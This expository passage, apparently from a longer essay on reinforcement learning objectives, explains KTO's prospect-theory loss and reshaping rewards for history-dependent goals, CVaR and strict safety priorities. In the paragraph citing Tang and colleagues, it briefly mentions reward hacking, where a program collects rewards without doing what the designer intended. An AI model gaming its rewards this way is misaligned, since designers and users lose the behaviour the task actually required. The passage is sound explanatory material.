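Training on the best of k answers still averages rewards. It treats a batch of k answers as one outcome, gives the batch the reward of its best answer, and averages over batches. The theorems on expected utility don't specify what counts as an outcome, so treating each answer as a separate outcome was also the designer's choice.

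### A loss function based on prospect theory

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, is a training method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It borrows from prospect theory the idea that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. Each training example is one answer with a label, good or bad. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

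r = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen earlier version. The value of the example is

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is good, and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad.

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own answers. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs weight good and bad answers. Training adjusts the model to raise the average value.

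With z₀ = 0 and β and both weights equal to 1, a good answer has a value of 0.5 if its probability hasn't changed. The value rises to 0.67 if the answer becomes twice as likely, 0.8 if four times, and 0.89 if eight times. Each doubling adds less value, so training does less to raise the probability of good answers that have already become more likely.

KTO only partly resembles prospect theory. Prospect theory gives losses more weight than gains, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), both of KTO's weights are 1 by default, so a developer has to add loss aversion deliberately. KTO's "gains" are also changes in a model's probabilities, which no user receives or feels, so evidence about how people choose between gambles gives little reason to expect this curve to suit those changes.

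KTO's practical advantage is that it can learn from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which a website can collect easily. The more common direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. *SLIME* (2026) reports that KTO copes with very unequal numbers of good and bad examples, and that earlier work found it at least as good as methods like DPO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts KTO to code, and *Step-KTO* (2025) labels the steps of a mathematical argument as well as the final answer. When steps have their own labels, a developer must again decide how to combine them.

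*Humanline* (2025) credits Ethayarajh and colleagues with a proof that DPO, KTO and two widely used reinforcement learning methods all contain a model of utility from prospect theory. The four methods differ in the shape of the value function and in how they set the reference point. If so, prospect theory can't explain why KTO would beat the others. It is also doubtful that prospect theory explains why any of them works, since researchers designed some of them without it in mind.

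### Keeping the sum and changing the rewards

A designer can keep the sum and put the unusual part of a goal into the rewards, so that existing algorithms and their guarantees still apply. Koenig and colleagues describe this as a common approach to goals that depend on history. For example, if the rule is to serve every customer within five minutes of their request, the state can record how long each customer has been waiting, and the agent can lose a reward whenever someone waits longer than that.

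Tang and colleagues object that writing rewards by hand is difficult, because a program may collect them without doing what the designer wanted. But they acknowledge that choosing an aggregation function is a design problem too. The lander that did not land had its original rewards but an unsuitable rule for combining them.

Changing the rewards can even deal with CVaR. Gagne and Dayan mention an equivalent formula, which for a total Z is

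CVaR = max over b of { b − E[shortfall of Z below b] ÷ α }

For any fixed benchmark b, this is an ordinary average of a score for the final total. In the example with state B, α is 10% and the right benchmark is 1. Final totals of 2 and 1 each score 1, a total of 0 scores 1 − 1 ÷ 0.1 = −9, and a total of −2 scores 1 − 3 ÷ 0.1 = −29. If the agent reaches B, gambling has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−29) = −2, while stopping scores −9, so the agent gambles, as it planned. At the start, the plan's expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, which equals its CVaR.

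This requires more computation. The state may have to include the agent's running total, and the designer has to solve the problem again for different benchmarks to find the best one. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) describes a general solution that uses an enlarged state and an outer search over benchmarks. The agent must also keep the original benchmark, because if it chose a new one at B, it would stop.

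Changing the rewards works best when the goal is an average of scores for whole runs and the agent can observe and store what the scores depend on. The example of the waiting customers meets both conditions. Changing the rewards also works in practice for best-of-several training, where Walder and Karkhanis transform the rewards in each batch and leave the rest of the training algorithm unchanged.

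Strict priority for safety is a borderline case. In a known environment with a finite number of fixed policies, a designer can calculate the smallest difference in risk between any two policies and set a penalty large enough to outweigh every possible reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that a single reward may be enough in this case. In an unknown environment, two policies might differ in risk by less than the designer allowed for, so no finite penalty is certain to be large enough.
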